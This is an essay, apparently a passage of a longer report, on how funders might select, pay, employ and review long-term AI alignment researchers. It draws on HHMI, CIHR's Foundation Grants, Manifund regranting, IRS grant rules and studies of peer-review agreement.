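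In the EigenTrust paper's simulations, the algorithm greatly reduced bad downloads even when up to 70% of users were colluding. Someone who downloads a file can find out whether it works, but Ana can't check her opinion of Ben's research that way. Two researchers who endorse only each other may be a clique, or they may be the only people who understand a neglected agenda, and the calculation treats both cases alike. It also gives a bad researcher and an unknown one the same score of zero. Because the weights always add up to 100%, someone comes first even if all the candidates are mediocre.

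The version in *Alignment Fellowship* tries to separate respect for a person from agreement with their agenda. Participants would rate each other's taste in people and research, and these ratings would determine how much influence each participant had. They would also estimate how much each person's agenda changes the chance of catastrophe, but those estimates would not affect anyone's influence. A researcher could then trust a rival's judgement while considering the rival's project useless. The organizer would start by inviting skilled people with a wide range of views, and would publish the ratings that participants agreed to share. Another commenter thought publication would encourage care, because anyone who gave thoughtless endorsements would show poor taste. Publication might also discourage people from giving a low rating to a colleague who could later review them.

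The commenter who proposed this had a demonstration ready within days, but conceded that it might work no better than asking the forum's members. The ranking is probably less useful to a funder than the record of who endorses whom. The funder could use that record to identify tight groups of researchers and avoid filling a panel from one of them.

### Betting on a judge's opinion

One commenter would rely on a single respected judge, such as Wentworth or the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, without making them read thousands of proposals. People would bet on which candidates the judge would find most promising, and the donor would fund those with the highest market prices unless the judge vetoed them. The judge would still have to review some candidates to settle the bets. For example, the judge could assess 10 of 200 candidates, chosen at random, and the organizers could cancel the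 bets on the rest. Nobody would know in advance which 10 would be chosen, so traders would have reason to think about all 200.

This is harder to manipulate than a vote, because friends who push up a candidate's price lose money if the judge is unimpressed. However, the market predicts the judge's opinion, which may be wrong. Another commenter pointed out that traders would efficiently lower the price of anyone exploring the judge's blind spots. A funder could run separate markets on three judges from rival agendas and award one place through each. Even then, the people who know enough to trade well would often be the candidates' colleagues, and with only a few places at stake there might not be many such traders.

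### Drawing lots

A lottery among candidates who pass a threshold removes favouritism from the last step, but not from the threshold. Suppose two agendas each have 20 equally good candidates, and the reviewers pass ten from the popular agenda and five from the other. If the reviewers then ranked the 15 to fill three places, they might choose only candidates from the popular agenda. A draw would reduce the effect of their bias, but the less popular agenda would still get only one place on average, compared with two for the other, and would get none about 26% of the time.

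A draw can also waste information. If one of the 15 is plainly the best, that person still has only a 20% chance of a place. Weaver would have rejected a lottery altogether. He told staff not to agonize over borderline candidates, but to fund only people about whom they had no doubt. That is good advice when judges agree on what excellence looks like, but in alignment, the candidates who raise no doubts may just be the ones whose assumptions are most widely shared. It seems better to use a lottery only for candidates whom the reviewers can't separate.

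### Canada's Foundation Grants

All these methods give more weight to the person than to the plan, and Canada's experience suggests this is risky. CIHR's Foundation Grants paid for up to seven years of research and emphasized the applicant's record, according to *Strategies to Prevent or Reduce Gender Bias in Peer Review*. CIHR ran the first competition in 2014 to give successful researchers room to follow new ideas. Reviewers based 75% of the first-stage score on the applicant's calibre and judged the quality of the research programme at the second stage.

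CIHR's *Key considerations for sunsetting the Foundation Grant program* compares Foundation Grant applicants from 2014 to 2018 with those who got grants. It makes the same comparison for CIHR's project grants. The Foundation Grant figures for women below are from before CIHR corrected the results. The U15 is a group of 15 large research universities.

| Group | Foundation applicants | Foundation holders | Project applicants | Project holders |
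|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 33.8% | 25.8% | 34.2% | 33.9% |
| Institutions outside the U15 | 9.7% | 2.1% | 11.5% | 9.2% |
| Clinical researchers | 18.5% | 11.5% | 18.3% | 16.4% |

These shares imply that women who applied for a Foundation Grant were about two-thirds as likely as men to get one. Applicants from smaller institutions were about a fifth as likely to succeed as those from the U15. The grants also went disproportionately to older researchers.

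CIHR responded by inviting extra women to the second stage when necessary and training reviewers to notice unconscious bias. With these changes, women made up 28.1% of applicants and 28.4% of holders, but the gap at the first stage persisted, and CIHR was unwilling to keep correcting it indefinitely. In April 2019 it announced that the competition then under way would be the last. CIHR had also hoped the scheme would reduce the burden on reviewers, but its *Message from the President* (2019) says it did not. A review committee had recommended major changes to the scheme but wanted to keep it.

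One objection is that none of these reasons concerns the research, since the four problems that CIHR examined were gender, age, institution size and field. CIHR's *Operating Support Program Evaluation* (2023), finished by early 2020, assessed the performance of the older grant programme, but for the Foundation Grants it assessed only relevance, design and delivery. A seven-year grant from the first competition would still have had about three years to run when CIHR decided to close the scheme. Since the benefits of HHMI's appointments took four or five years to appear, CIHR could hardly have known whether its own grants were working.

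This is a fair criticism of closing the scheme, but it does not account for the gaps. Unequal results don't prove that reviewers were biased, because strong researchers do cluster at large universities and track records may reflect real differences in experience. But women fell behind when reviewers scored the person and did not fall further behind when they scored the research, which is hard to explain if women's research was weaker.

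Other papers report similar results. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* reports that women who apply for grants generally do as well as men, unless reviewers focus on the quality of the researcher. *Gender differences in grant and personnel award funding rates* found that, over 15 years of CIHR funding before the Foundation Grants, women's success rate was 6.6 percentage points below men's in awards to people and 3.2 points below in grants for research. In *Male applicants are more likely to be awarded fellowships than female applicants*, Kyogoku and Wada (2023) found that men did better in all five categories of a Japanese national fellowship scheme. They described this as a gap and not as proof of bias.

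Alignment reviewers could easily make similar mistakes with different markers of status, such as a job at a famous company or a large following on a forum. Weaver's notes show how far personal judgement can drift from scientific merit. He argued that a candidate's character mattered by describing a man who was almost certainly the world's best expert on the genetics of oak trees but had no job, because he didn't bathe and swore too much for people to work with him. An alignment theorist who works alone could do good research despite bad manners.

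### A workable procedure

A funder can reduce most of these problems by asking each adviser to assess only what they can judge fairly. Suppose it has three places. Anyone may apply, and nominators may put forward people who would not think of applying. Each application contains up to three pieces of work and explains what the candidate contributed to each and why it matters. First-round reviewers score the work and do not rate the candidate's calibre separately. They will still recognize some candidates, but they will at least have to justify their scores with evidence from the work.

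The funder should employ someone with research training to match reviewers to candidates. Gluckman and colleagues recommended such staff to CIHR, where matching software had failed and caused a series of other problems. They also wanted applicants who pass the first round to be able to respond to their reviewers. Responses would be especially useful in alignment, where a reviewer from another research agenda may have misunderstood an assumption.

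Strict conflict-of-interest rules would disqualify most of the experts, so the rules should let people with conflicts provide information but not score candidates. Coauthors from the past few years, supervisors, colleagues and rival applicants would not score a candidate, and employees of an AI company would not score work that supports or criticizes their employer's methods. The funder could still ask them factual questions, such as whether a proof is correct or which author had the main idea. Everyone would declare their funders and advisory roles, and the funder would avoid using two reviewers who depend on the same donor.

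Each shortlisted candidate would then have four reviewers. One would work on the candidate's own agenda and compare the candidate's work with the best in that area. Another, from a rival agenda, would accept the candidate's assumptions for the sake of argument and judge whether the conclusions follow. Two from neighbouring fields would check the parts they understand. A neuroscientist could assess the claims about the hypothalamus for someone like Byrnes, and an economist or statistician could check the mathematics of an auditing scheme. None of them could say for certain that an agenda matters, but an error shared by one group is less likely to get past all four.

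A procedure like this would still tend to reject candidates who divide opinion, so one place in three should be open to someone with a single strong advocate. Any reviewer without a conflict of interest could put forward one candidate per round, with a signed statement explaining what the other reviewers had missed. The other reviewers could block the candidate by showing a factual error or misconduct, but not because they disliked the research agenda. If several candidates had advocates, the panel would choose between them, or draw lots if it could not agree.

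The closest thing to a test of this idea is Manifund's regranting programme, which since 2023 has given individuals budgets to spend on their own judgement. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever* describes how Joel Becker paid $7,200 for five weeks of research by Rob Long, an expert on AI consciousness who was unsure whether to ask for support. Long later founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million. Four other regrantors gave $143,000 to help start the research group Timaeus, which later merged with another organization and received $160 million from Coefficient Giving.

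These cases are encouraging, but Manifund picked them from 331 grants while raising money for the programme. Later funding also shows that the regrantors anticipated what bigger funders would like, which is not quite the same as finding good research that others would have missed. Manifund says many of its best regrantors have worked at AI labs, so advocates would need to follow the same conflict rules as everyone else. The funder should keep each advocate's statement, reread it when the appointment comes up for renewal, and stop inviting advocates whose candidates repeatedly disappoint.

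It should also compare applicants with appointees by sex, institution and agenda, as CIHR did. If a third of applicants were women and a shortlist of 30 had the same bias as the Foundation Grants, it would contain about eight women instead of ten, which could easily happen by chance. The three appointments made each round would be even weaker evidence. Several funders would probably have to pool their figures for years to detect a gap of that size.

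## Setting the length, employer and budget of an appointment

For a first round, a funder's safest offer is probably a five-year term and a budget that depends on whether the researcher runs experiments, with a nonprofit employing anyone who has no university post. The length is the hardest part to settle because it depends on how soon AI will change alignment research.

### Slow research and fast AI

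HHMI's investigators began to outperform comparable biologists only after four to five years, so a short appointment might end before the benefits appeared. But AI may change so much in five years that slow work is finished too late to be useful.

The best recent evidence on the speed of change is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025. METR spent 11 weeks on the assessment, saw data on unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team tentatively attributed about 80% of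 the current acceleration to AI helping with the research.

The factor of two is uncertain. Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and a figure of 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. Most open problems in alignment also lack the clear answers that well-specified tasks have.

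If the pace stays doubled, five years will bring as much improvement as ten years at the old rate. At 1.4 times the old pace, they will bring seven years' worth. Someone who starts in 2027 on a safety method for today's models will probably have to make it work on very different ones.

Some people expect far more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz quotes a forecast by Benjamin Todd in which AI could be doing nearly all of Anthropic's research by the end of 2027. A seven-year appointment that began in January 2027 would then have six years left. Cotra's extrapolation relies on a speed-up that METR could measure only loosely, while Todd's extends Anthropic's internal data on its AI research. But recent forecasts have also been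 too low. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

If a new kind of system makes an appointee's research agenda obsolete, the appointee is free to move to another, so fast change in AI isn't always a reason to avoid long appointments. The case against a long appointment is much stronger if AI will soon do the research better and more cheaply than the appointee could.

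A funder can use its own guess about the yearly risk that an appointee's work stops mattering to estimate how many years of the appointment will be useful. Suppose this risk is the same in every year after the first, and that the work stops mattering permanently, either because AI has taken over the research or because the important decisions have already been made. The table gives the expected number of useful years.

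| Yearly chance that the work stops mattering | Three-year term | Five-year term | Seven-year term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.9 | 4.5 | 6.0 |
| 10% | 2.7 | 4.1 | 5.2 |
| 30% | 2.2 | 2.8 | 3.1 |

At 5%, the sixth and seventh years add 1.5 useful years for two years' pay. At 30%, they add only 0.3.

Five years is also long enough to get most of the benefit of exploring. In the earlier example based on Manso's model, trying the new method first was worth 18% over seven periods. The same calculation gives 15% over five periods and 9% over three.

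### Seven years, five years or a rolling three

A *rolling term* has no end date. The funder ends it by giving three years' notice, which takes the place of a phase-out. The next table compares it with fixed terms that end in a two-year phase-out, for a researcher who costs $500,000 a year.

| | Seven-year term | Five-year term | Rolling three-year term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest possible commitment | 9 years, $4.5 million | 7 years, $3.5 million | 3 years, $1.5 million |
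| Still owed if the funder loses confidence after two years | 7 years, $3.5 million | 5 years, $2.5 million | 3 years, $1.5 million |
| Researcher's security at its lowest before any phase-out or notice begins | 2 years | 2 years | 3 years |

A seven-year term suits a funder who thinks AI is unlikely to take over alignment research for a decade or more, or who wants basic theory that would apply to almost any powerful system. A rolling term suits a funder who expects enormous changes within about three years but isn't certain. The funder has to fund only three more years if the changes come, and the appointment continues if they don't. Five years is a reasonable compromise for a funder who finds both futures plausible.

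A candidate who expects AI to automate research by 2028 will not care much about a promise of funding in 2033. A funder that offered seven years at modest pay might therefore attract mostly people who expect slow progress, and get a narrower range of research than it wanted.

The weakness of a rolling term is that the funder can end it at any time. In Manso's model, short contracts make exploration more expensive. If the funder checked for results before each yearly extension, the researcher would again need to produce something every year. The contract can prevent this by making extensions automatic unless a full review goes badly, and by allowing such reviews only every three or four years.

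A funder could also combine the two by starting with a fixed five-year term and giving researchers who pass the review a rolling three-year term. The fixed term protects the first risky project. The rolling term spares productive researchers from having to prepare every few years for losing their jobs. A funder who takes the 30% row of the first table seriously should skip the fixed term and start with the rolling one.

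An appointment can allow for AI automating the field by letting money for assistants be spent on computing instead, without changing the salary. This would be better than a clause that ends the appointment if the field is automated, because nobody has a good definition of that event and the researcher would have to worry about who decides that it has happened.

### Who should be the employer?

Professors should usually stay at their universities. The university runs the payroll, provides insurance and a pension, can sponsor a visa, and usually still has a job for them when the appointment ends. In return it expects some teaching and a contribution to overheads, the general costs of buildings and administration. If the total award is fixed at $500,000 and the university adds 15% to the researcher's budget for overheads, that budget is about $435,000. At 50%, it is about $333,000. A funder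 should therefore agree on the overhead rate with the university before announcing the size of the award.

A funder can also pay rent for the space, as HHMI does. If an investigator leaves early with a gift of research money, HHMI still pays the host rent for the remaining months. A university that recovers its actual costs has less reason to insist on a percentage.

For an independent researcher, the best employer is probably a nonprofit. According to FAR.AI's *Research Engineer*, the research nonprofit employs its US staff directly and its other staff through an *employer of record*, a firm that legally employs people on behalf of an organization with no office in their country. FAR.AI sponsors visas for people who work in Berkeley and can hire remotely in most countries, so a good candidate in Brazil or Poland would not have to emigrate.

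Nonprofits can offer generous benefits. METR's *Careers* lists health and life insurance, 21 weeks of parental leave, and pension contributions that match the employee's own, up to 8% of salary. A new scheme with three appointees would struggle to arrange all this itself, and might do better to pay an existing nonprofit to employ them. That nonprofit will have its own agenda, so the contract should state that appointees choose their research and that the nonprofit's managers can't reassign them.

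A grant to an individual is easy for the researcher to understand and requires no host. But grantees have to buy their own insurance, get no paid leave, and have no employer to sponsor a visa. These drawbacks are tolerable for a six-month trial but serious over five years, particularly for people with children, whom longer appointments should help most.

### The American tax rule

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax authority, must also approve a private foundation's procedures before the foundation makes grants to individuals for study or similar purposes. Private foundations are charities that usually get their money from one family or company. Without approval, the foundation may owe an excise tax on the grants. To get approval, the foundation must show that it chooses people objectively and without discrimination, that its procedure is likely to result in the work the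 money is for, and that it will supervise the grants. One approval covers later programmes as long as the procedures stay much the same.

These conditions leave room for open-ended research. According to the IRS's *IRC Section 4945(g) Individual Grants*, a grant's purpose can be to improve someone's scientific skill or talent, so the foundation does not need to name a project. It does need a reasonably broad pool of candidates, and the people who choose must not be able to gain privately from the choice. A donor who picked three friends would have trouble meeting either condition. Conflict-of-interest rules, which a small field needs anyway, would help meet the second.

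The foundation must also keep records on every grantee, including the annual reports mentioned in the IRS's *Advance approval of private foundation grants*. An appointee could meet this requirement with a short account of the year's work, which the foundation can file without using it to decide on renewal.

According to an older IRS training text, a foundation that applies properly for approval of its procedures and hears nothing for 45 days can treat them as approved until told otherwise. One foundation relied on this rule, and the IRS later rejected its procedures. In a 1981 ruling, the IRS taxed the foundation's renewals but not the remaining payments on fixed-sum grants it had already awarded. A five-year grant with a fixed total is therefore safer than five one-year grants. The yearly extensions of a rolling term might count as renewals, so a foundation should get an answer from the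 IRS before it promises a rolling term.

Employing the researcher directly mostly avoids the problem, because the IRS does not ordinarily treat salaries as grants. Sending the money through a university may not avoid it. The exemption for grants that pass through another organization applies when that organization chooses the recipient "completely independently" of the foundation. A foundation that gives a university money for a researcher it has already chosen may not qualify, and should take legal advice first. The exemption is more useful to a donor willing to let a nonprofit run the whole selection.

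### What alignment researchers can earn elsewhere

AI companies pay far more than any scheme in this field could. Anthropic's employees cost an average of $106,920 each a month in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1.28 million a year, according to *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026). Ten people at that rate would cost $64 million over five years.

Much of this is stock. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports Negative 3% GAAP Margin After Stock Compensation and Related Expenses* reports $1.07 billion in stock-based pay for the same quarter. If Kabir's total of $1.7 billion includes it, the rest comes to about $475,000 a year per employee. That is within the $350,000 to $500,000 salary range in Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, which lists equity in addition to salary.

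Nonprofit pay varies widely. FAR.AI offers research engineers $100,000 to $190,000. METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Research* advertisement lists a base salary of $250,000 to $450,000, and METR will consider much more for exceptional people. Its *Member of Technical Staff* advertisement lists $286,000 to $503,000. A funder competing with METR's offers would therefore need about twice the salary budget of one competing with FAR.AI's.

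University pay depends on rank, subject and country, and the funder may not have to cover all of it. Paying the whole salary, as HHMI does, costs more than adding to the university's funds, as the Canadian chairs do, but it gives the university less reason to ask for the professor's time.

Some people would work for much less. A commenter on *Alignment Fellowship* thought $75,000 a year would bring most of the benefit, and that even $20,000 to $25,000 a year for three years would be a relief to many people. The same commenter once paid about $12,000 to train a mathematics PhD for roughly a year. The grantee later found "glitch tokens", odd strings of text that make language models misbehave, and the post about them became one of the most popular on the Alignment Forum. This is a single success that the donor chose to mention, but it shows that a small grant can produce good results.

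Low pay helps a funder by discouraging people who mainly want money, but it also discourages people with families or debts. A candidate who accepts it may have savings rather than unusual dedication. Another suggestion in that discussion was to ask candidates what they earn now and what they would need, which would probably work better than one salary for everybody.

### Theorists, experimentalists and AI agents

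A theorist can do a lot with only a salary. A funder with $200,000 a year could pay $150,000 in salary, add an assumed 25% for benefits and payroll taxes, and have $12,500 left for travel and AI subscriptions.

An experimentalist also needs staff and computing. Suppose the researcher earns $190,000 and hires a junior engineer at $100,000. With the same 25% added for benefits, the two cost $362,500 a year. Renting eight AI chips at an assumed $3 an hour each costs about $210,000 a year if they run constantly, or $105,000 if they run half the time. With the chips running half the time, a $500,000 budget leaves about $32,000 for travel, software and the host's charges. If the researcher instead earned $350,000, the middle of METR's range, their salary and benefits alone would cost $437,500. A $500,000 budget therefore can't cover both a small laboratory and a salary close to company rates.

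Some experiments also need things that aren't for sale. Eight rented chips are enough for many studies of smaller open models, but not for training a leading one, and companies don't rent out their unreleased models. OpenAI argues that the leading companies are best placed for work that depends on such models and a lot of computing, but have no particular advantage in many other kinds of research. OpenAI has an interest in this division of labour, but its argument seems right on cost. A theorist gives up little by working outside these companies, whereas an experimentalist who does so has to choose problems that suit the available equipment or negotiate access.

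Cheap AI agents reduce the need for staff. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR (2026) concludes that if this code is as good and as concise as before, coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output. In one standard model, a researcher who used to spend half their time coding would produce √8, or about 2.8, times as much. But the assumption about quality and length is a big one, because agents may simply write longer code.

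Agents do much less to reduce the need for computing. Cotra uses a model in which progress depends equally on labour and experimental computing, so doubling output with the same computing requires labour to be four times as productive. Cotra's rough guess is that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive. In this model, an experimentalist with the same advantage and an unchanged computing budget would get about 3.2 (√10) times as much done. Researchers elsewhere would probably gain less, because Anthropic's staff use AI models that others don't have.

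The same model implies that half of an experimentalist's budget should go to computing, however cheap labour becomes. The savings come from the other half, where agents can replace some assistants. In the example above, the $125,000 for a junior engineer might be better spent on agents and more chips. But then nobody gets trained, and the appointee has to check all the agents' work alone.

Agents probably raise costs a little for theorists. A theorist who could never justify hiring an engineer can now have an agent build a small experiment to test an idea, and will want some computing power to run it. The gap in costs between theorists and experimentalists may therefore narrow, though the largest experiments will stay expensive. Companies already spend heavily on AI. Anthropic reports spending more on its internal use of AI than on its employees, although *KI vor Menschen?* (2026) points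 out that the comparison depends on an accounting trick.

Nobody can predict these prices five years ahead, so appointees should be able to move money between staff, agents and computing without asking, and to save some of it. HHMI lets investigators carry forward up to $500,000 of unspent laboratory money after a phase-out begins. An alignment funder could let researchers carry forward a smaller amount throughout the appointment, so that someone who spends two years thinking can pay for a large experiment in the third.

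### A ten-person pilot

Suppose a funder appoints ten people for five years and promises each a two-year phase-out at full budget.

| Ten appointees | Cost per year | Five-year term | Phase-out for all ten | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at $500,000 | $5 million | $25 million | $10 million | $35 million |
| Five at $500,000, five at $200,000 | $3.5 million | $17.5 million | $7 million | $24.5 million |
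| All theorists at $200,000 | $2 million | $10 million | $4 million | $14 million |

The cheapest version costs about as much as one HHMI investigator over nine years, and the most expensive costs about as much as the Long-Term Future Fund gave away over its whole existence. These figures exclude the cost of the staff and reviewers who run the scheme.

For $35 million, a funder could support 25 theorists for the full seven years instead of ten experimentalists. That isn't necessarily better value, because some important questions need experiments, and it may be hard to find 25 theorists who deserve such a commitment, or people able to judge them.

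The funder will probably not have to pay for all ten phase-outs at once. At the failure rate of HHMI's first reviews in the 1990s, one or two of the ten researchers would enter a phase-out, costing $1 million to $2 million at the higher budget. The funder should still set aside the full $10 million at the start, because it might end all ten appointments together if its own money ran out, which is when the researchers would most need the promised money. That amount will be enough if the reserve's earnings keep up with rising pay.

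If the funder then renews eight people for another five years, it needs $20 million of new money. The two who leave use $2 million of the reserve, and the remaining $8 million is exactly enough to guarantee a phase-out for the other eight. A rolling three-year term requires a larger reserve, $15 million for ten people at $500,000 a year, because the funder always owes everyone three years of funding.

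A donor that can't set aside the reserve should appoint fewer people. With $14 million, for instance, it could appoint four people at $500,000 and keep every promise, but if it appointed five, it would have to hope that most of them did well.

### Outside work, shares, publication and leave

HHMI's limits on outside posts are a good starting point. An appointee could spend up to a fifth of their time on teaching, advising or reviewing, and should tell the funder about any paid work. Running an organization should be treated differently because it usually crowds out research. HHMI also denies its early-departure gift to investigators who leave for a company job it would not have approved, so they cannot take that research money with them.

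Banning all work with companies would be too strict for experimentalists, who may need to spend time inside one to study its models. The appointment could allow up to a year of unpaid leave, during which the company pays the researcher and the term pauses.

Company shares are harder to deal with. Anthropic's stock-based pay comes to roughly $800,000 a year per employee, so someone who leaves after three years could own shares worth many times their new salary. They might gain more from a rise in the share price than from the funder's pay. Banning share ownership would rule out some of the most experienced candidates, who may not be free to sell until the company goes public. The funder could instead require appointees to disclose their shares, accept no new ones, and sell within a year of being able to. Until they have sold, they should not assess that company's safety for the funder. Their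 independence from the funder needs separate protection.

Appointees should normally be able to publish whatever and wherever they like without the funder's approval. They should also be free to delay or withhold work that would make dangerous AI easier to build. When they need a company's data, the company will want some control over what becomes public. METR's arrangement with Anthropic is a useful precedent. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. An appointee should not sign an access agreement with weaker terms than these.

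Time lost to leave or long illness should be added to the end of the term, and the review date should move by the same amount. METR's 21 weeks of parental leave would take up 8% of a five-year appointment, and a researcher who lost that time would have less work to show at the review. Adding 21 weeks costs about $81,000 for someone with a budget of $200,000 a year.

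## Judging past work when researchers disagree about progress

A renewal panel must decide whether another term for the same researcher is likely to be worth more than a first term for someone new. If terms last five years and the review comes about a year before the end, the panel has about four years of work to judge. Outsiders can often check whether that work is sound. Judging whether it mattered is much harder, because two reviewers can agree that a theorem is correct and still disagree about whether it will make any AI system safer.

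Reviewers also can't judge past work just by counting successes, because twelve competent papers may have changed nothing. A researcher who spent three years showing that a promising method can't work may have saved other people a great deal of time.

### Why the usual signals are weak

In most sciences a panel could start with journal articles, but alignment researchers put much of their work elsewhere. The Shallow Review, a guide to the field in 2025, had to search every post on the Alignment Forum and every LessWrong post about AI, as well as the usual papers. It collected over 2,000 links and kept about 700. Some good ideas never become posts. In a comment on Manifund, Byrnes argues that written back-and-forth has long been central to intellectual progress, citing Darwin's 7,500 letters and Einstein's 14,000. If a researcher's best idea is in a reply to someone else's post, a publication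 list will omit it.

Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, tried to judge past grants, not all of them for alignment, mostly from public information. Of 23 grants that were at least two years old, 11 had gone as well as expected or better and 6 had disappointed. Sempere found very little on the other 6, which had received 36% of the money. Some of these grantees, who at first seemed to have failed, turned out to have produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. Even working alone, Sempere left out five more grants, almost a fifth of the full list, because of perceived conflicts of interest.

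Some work is missing from the public record because it would be dangerous to publish or because a company redacted it. A panel that counts only public work penalizes researchers for being cautious. But researchers who have done little can also use secrecy as an excuse, so someone has to read the private work.

Citations favour popular agendas, and even in biology they are a poor guide to individual papers. The Wellcome Trust, a British funder of medical research, had pairs of experts rate nearly 700 papers within months of publication. *Looking for Landmarks* (Allen, Jones and colleagues, 2009) found a correlation of 0.45 between these ratings and citations three years later. A correlation of that size is useful for comparing hundreds of papers but not for judging five. One paper that got the top rating from both experts had 27 citations, while another with a combined rating of 3 out of 8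 had 174.

Acceptance at a leading machine learning conference is becoming a weaker signal too. Submissions to ICML rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026 (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*). At ICLR, the number of reviewed papers grew from 4,833 to 40,458 between the 2023 and 2027 conferences. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) used the public ratings to simulate which papers get in. In the simulation, reviewers rejected one in eight of the best tenth of papers in 2023 and one in four in 2027. The paper mentions AI writing tools as a common explanation for the growth but has no data to test it. Whatever the cause, AI tools make an extra paper easy to produce, so a long list of papers is no longer much evidence of effort.

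### Agent foundations and evaluations

One well-documented disagreement is about *agent foundations*, the mathematical study of how an ideal reasoner would form beliefs and make decisions, including about itself. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, centred its research on this field. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a funder now called Coefficient Giving, collected internal and external reviews of three MIRI papers and published them as *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda*. One of the papers was about how a formal logical system can reason about itself.

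Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite "strong reservations" about the research. Its technical advisers thought other research could do more to reduce the risks from advanced AI, according to a summary of Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2016). They also agreed that MIRI's work was unlikely to help if deep learning, the method behind today's AI, led to transformative AI within 20 years.

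MIRI (2016) replied that two of its earlier papers had led directly to a more significant, then unpublished result on *logical induction*, a method for giving reasonable probabilities to mathematical conjectures before anyone can prove them. This made MIRI more confident than the reviewers that the papers had been important steps. It conceded that its explanations might have been weak, or that the importance of the results was "inherently difficult to assess from the papers alone".

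In 2017 Open Philanthropy renewed its support with $3.75 million over three years. It recalled that in 2016 it had doubted the value of the approach compared with others and had found the technical quality hard to evaluate. More time could help with the second problem, because a panel that met after logical induction came out had more to judge than one that met six months earlier. The advisers' main objection was about what kind of AI people would build, which no theorem could settle. Deep learning still dominates the field ten years later, which supports the advisers' objection. But someone who thinks that very capable deep-learning systems will need a theory of ideal reasoning can accept all this and still value the work.

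Two surveys found strong support for evaluations, which test whether AI systems can do dangerous things. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked 53 specialists about 105 research areas, and six of the ten ranked most promising were about better evaluations of dangerous capabilities. The case for evaluations is that developers and governments can use the results now to prepare for emerging risks. An earlier survey of about 125 alignment researchers, reported in AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, found the most enthusiasm for evaluations and for interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, and the least for theory.

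AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, suspects that people prefer these areas because progress there is quick, measurable and prestigious. It calls them "something of a local optimum", meaning the best of the nearby options but not the best overall. The company wants to pursue neglected approaches, so it would gain if others accepted this argument. However, its respondents gave the argument some support, as they generally thought that current research was not on track to solve alignment and did not cover the plausible approaches well.

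The specialists' ranking also favors manageable problems, because *Expert Survey* multiplies a score for importance by one for tractability, each out of five. A vital but very hard problem with scores of 5 and 2 gets 10 points, while a fairly important and manageable one with two 4s gets 16. That makes sense for choosing next year's projects, but long appointments exist partly to let people work on very hard problems. Some of the averages come from very few people, apparently four for tests of hacking ability and nine for the monitoring of AI agents.

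### How often reviewers agree

The organizers of NeurIPS, another leading machine learning conference, measured agreement directly in 2014 by sending 166 papers to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees disagreed about 43 of them, or 26%, and that each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

In 2021, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 882 papers (*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, 2023). The two committees disagreed about 23% of them, compared with an expected 35% if they had chosen at random. Many of these papers were borderline, and the figure falls to 16% if near misses count as agreement. But the committees agreed least about the papers they rated highest. One chose 29 papers to highlight and the other 25, with 3 in common. For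 24 papers, everyone on one committee wanted to accept and everyone on the other wanted to reject.

More recent estimates are no more encouraging. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) estimates that two ICLR committees would have disagreed about 20% to 25% of papers between 2017 and 2025, with no clear trend. Arbuzov and colleagues found that reviewers' first ratings became less informative every year from 2023 to 2027. These results are compatible because Huang used scores from after the reviewers' discussions, in which Arbuzov and colleagues also found no trend through 2025. In their model of the 2027 conference, a second set of reviewers would accept only 47% of the papers that the first set accepted, compared with 32% if they chose at random.

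Discussion seems to increase agreement among reviewers without necessarily improving their judgments. At ICLR 2025, the correlation between two reviews of the same paper rose from 0.15 to 0.33 after authors had replied and reviewers had talked. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated similar score changes without adding new information about the papers. Agreement still rose, but the share of accepted papers that deserved their place fell from 61% to 58%. Real discussions can add information, which the simulation left out. At NeurIPS in 2021, though, the correlation between the two committees' average scores rose only from 0.575 before discussion to 0.586 after it.

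Grant reviewers do about as badly. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analysed reviews from four Norwegian funders. The reliability of a single review was between 0.18 and 0.29, where 1 would mean that scores reflected only differences between applications. If one review has reliability *r*, the average of *k* independent reviews has reliability *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). With *r* at 0.25, five reviews give a reliability of 0.63 and nine give 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability. Few alignment appointees have nine suitable reviewers. Subject experts also disagreed about 15% more than ordinary panel members, perhaps because they noticed more points to disagree on.

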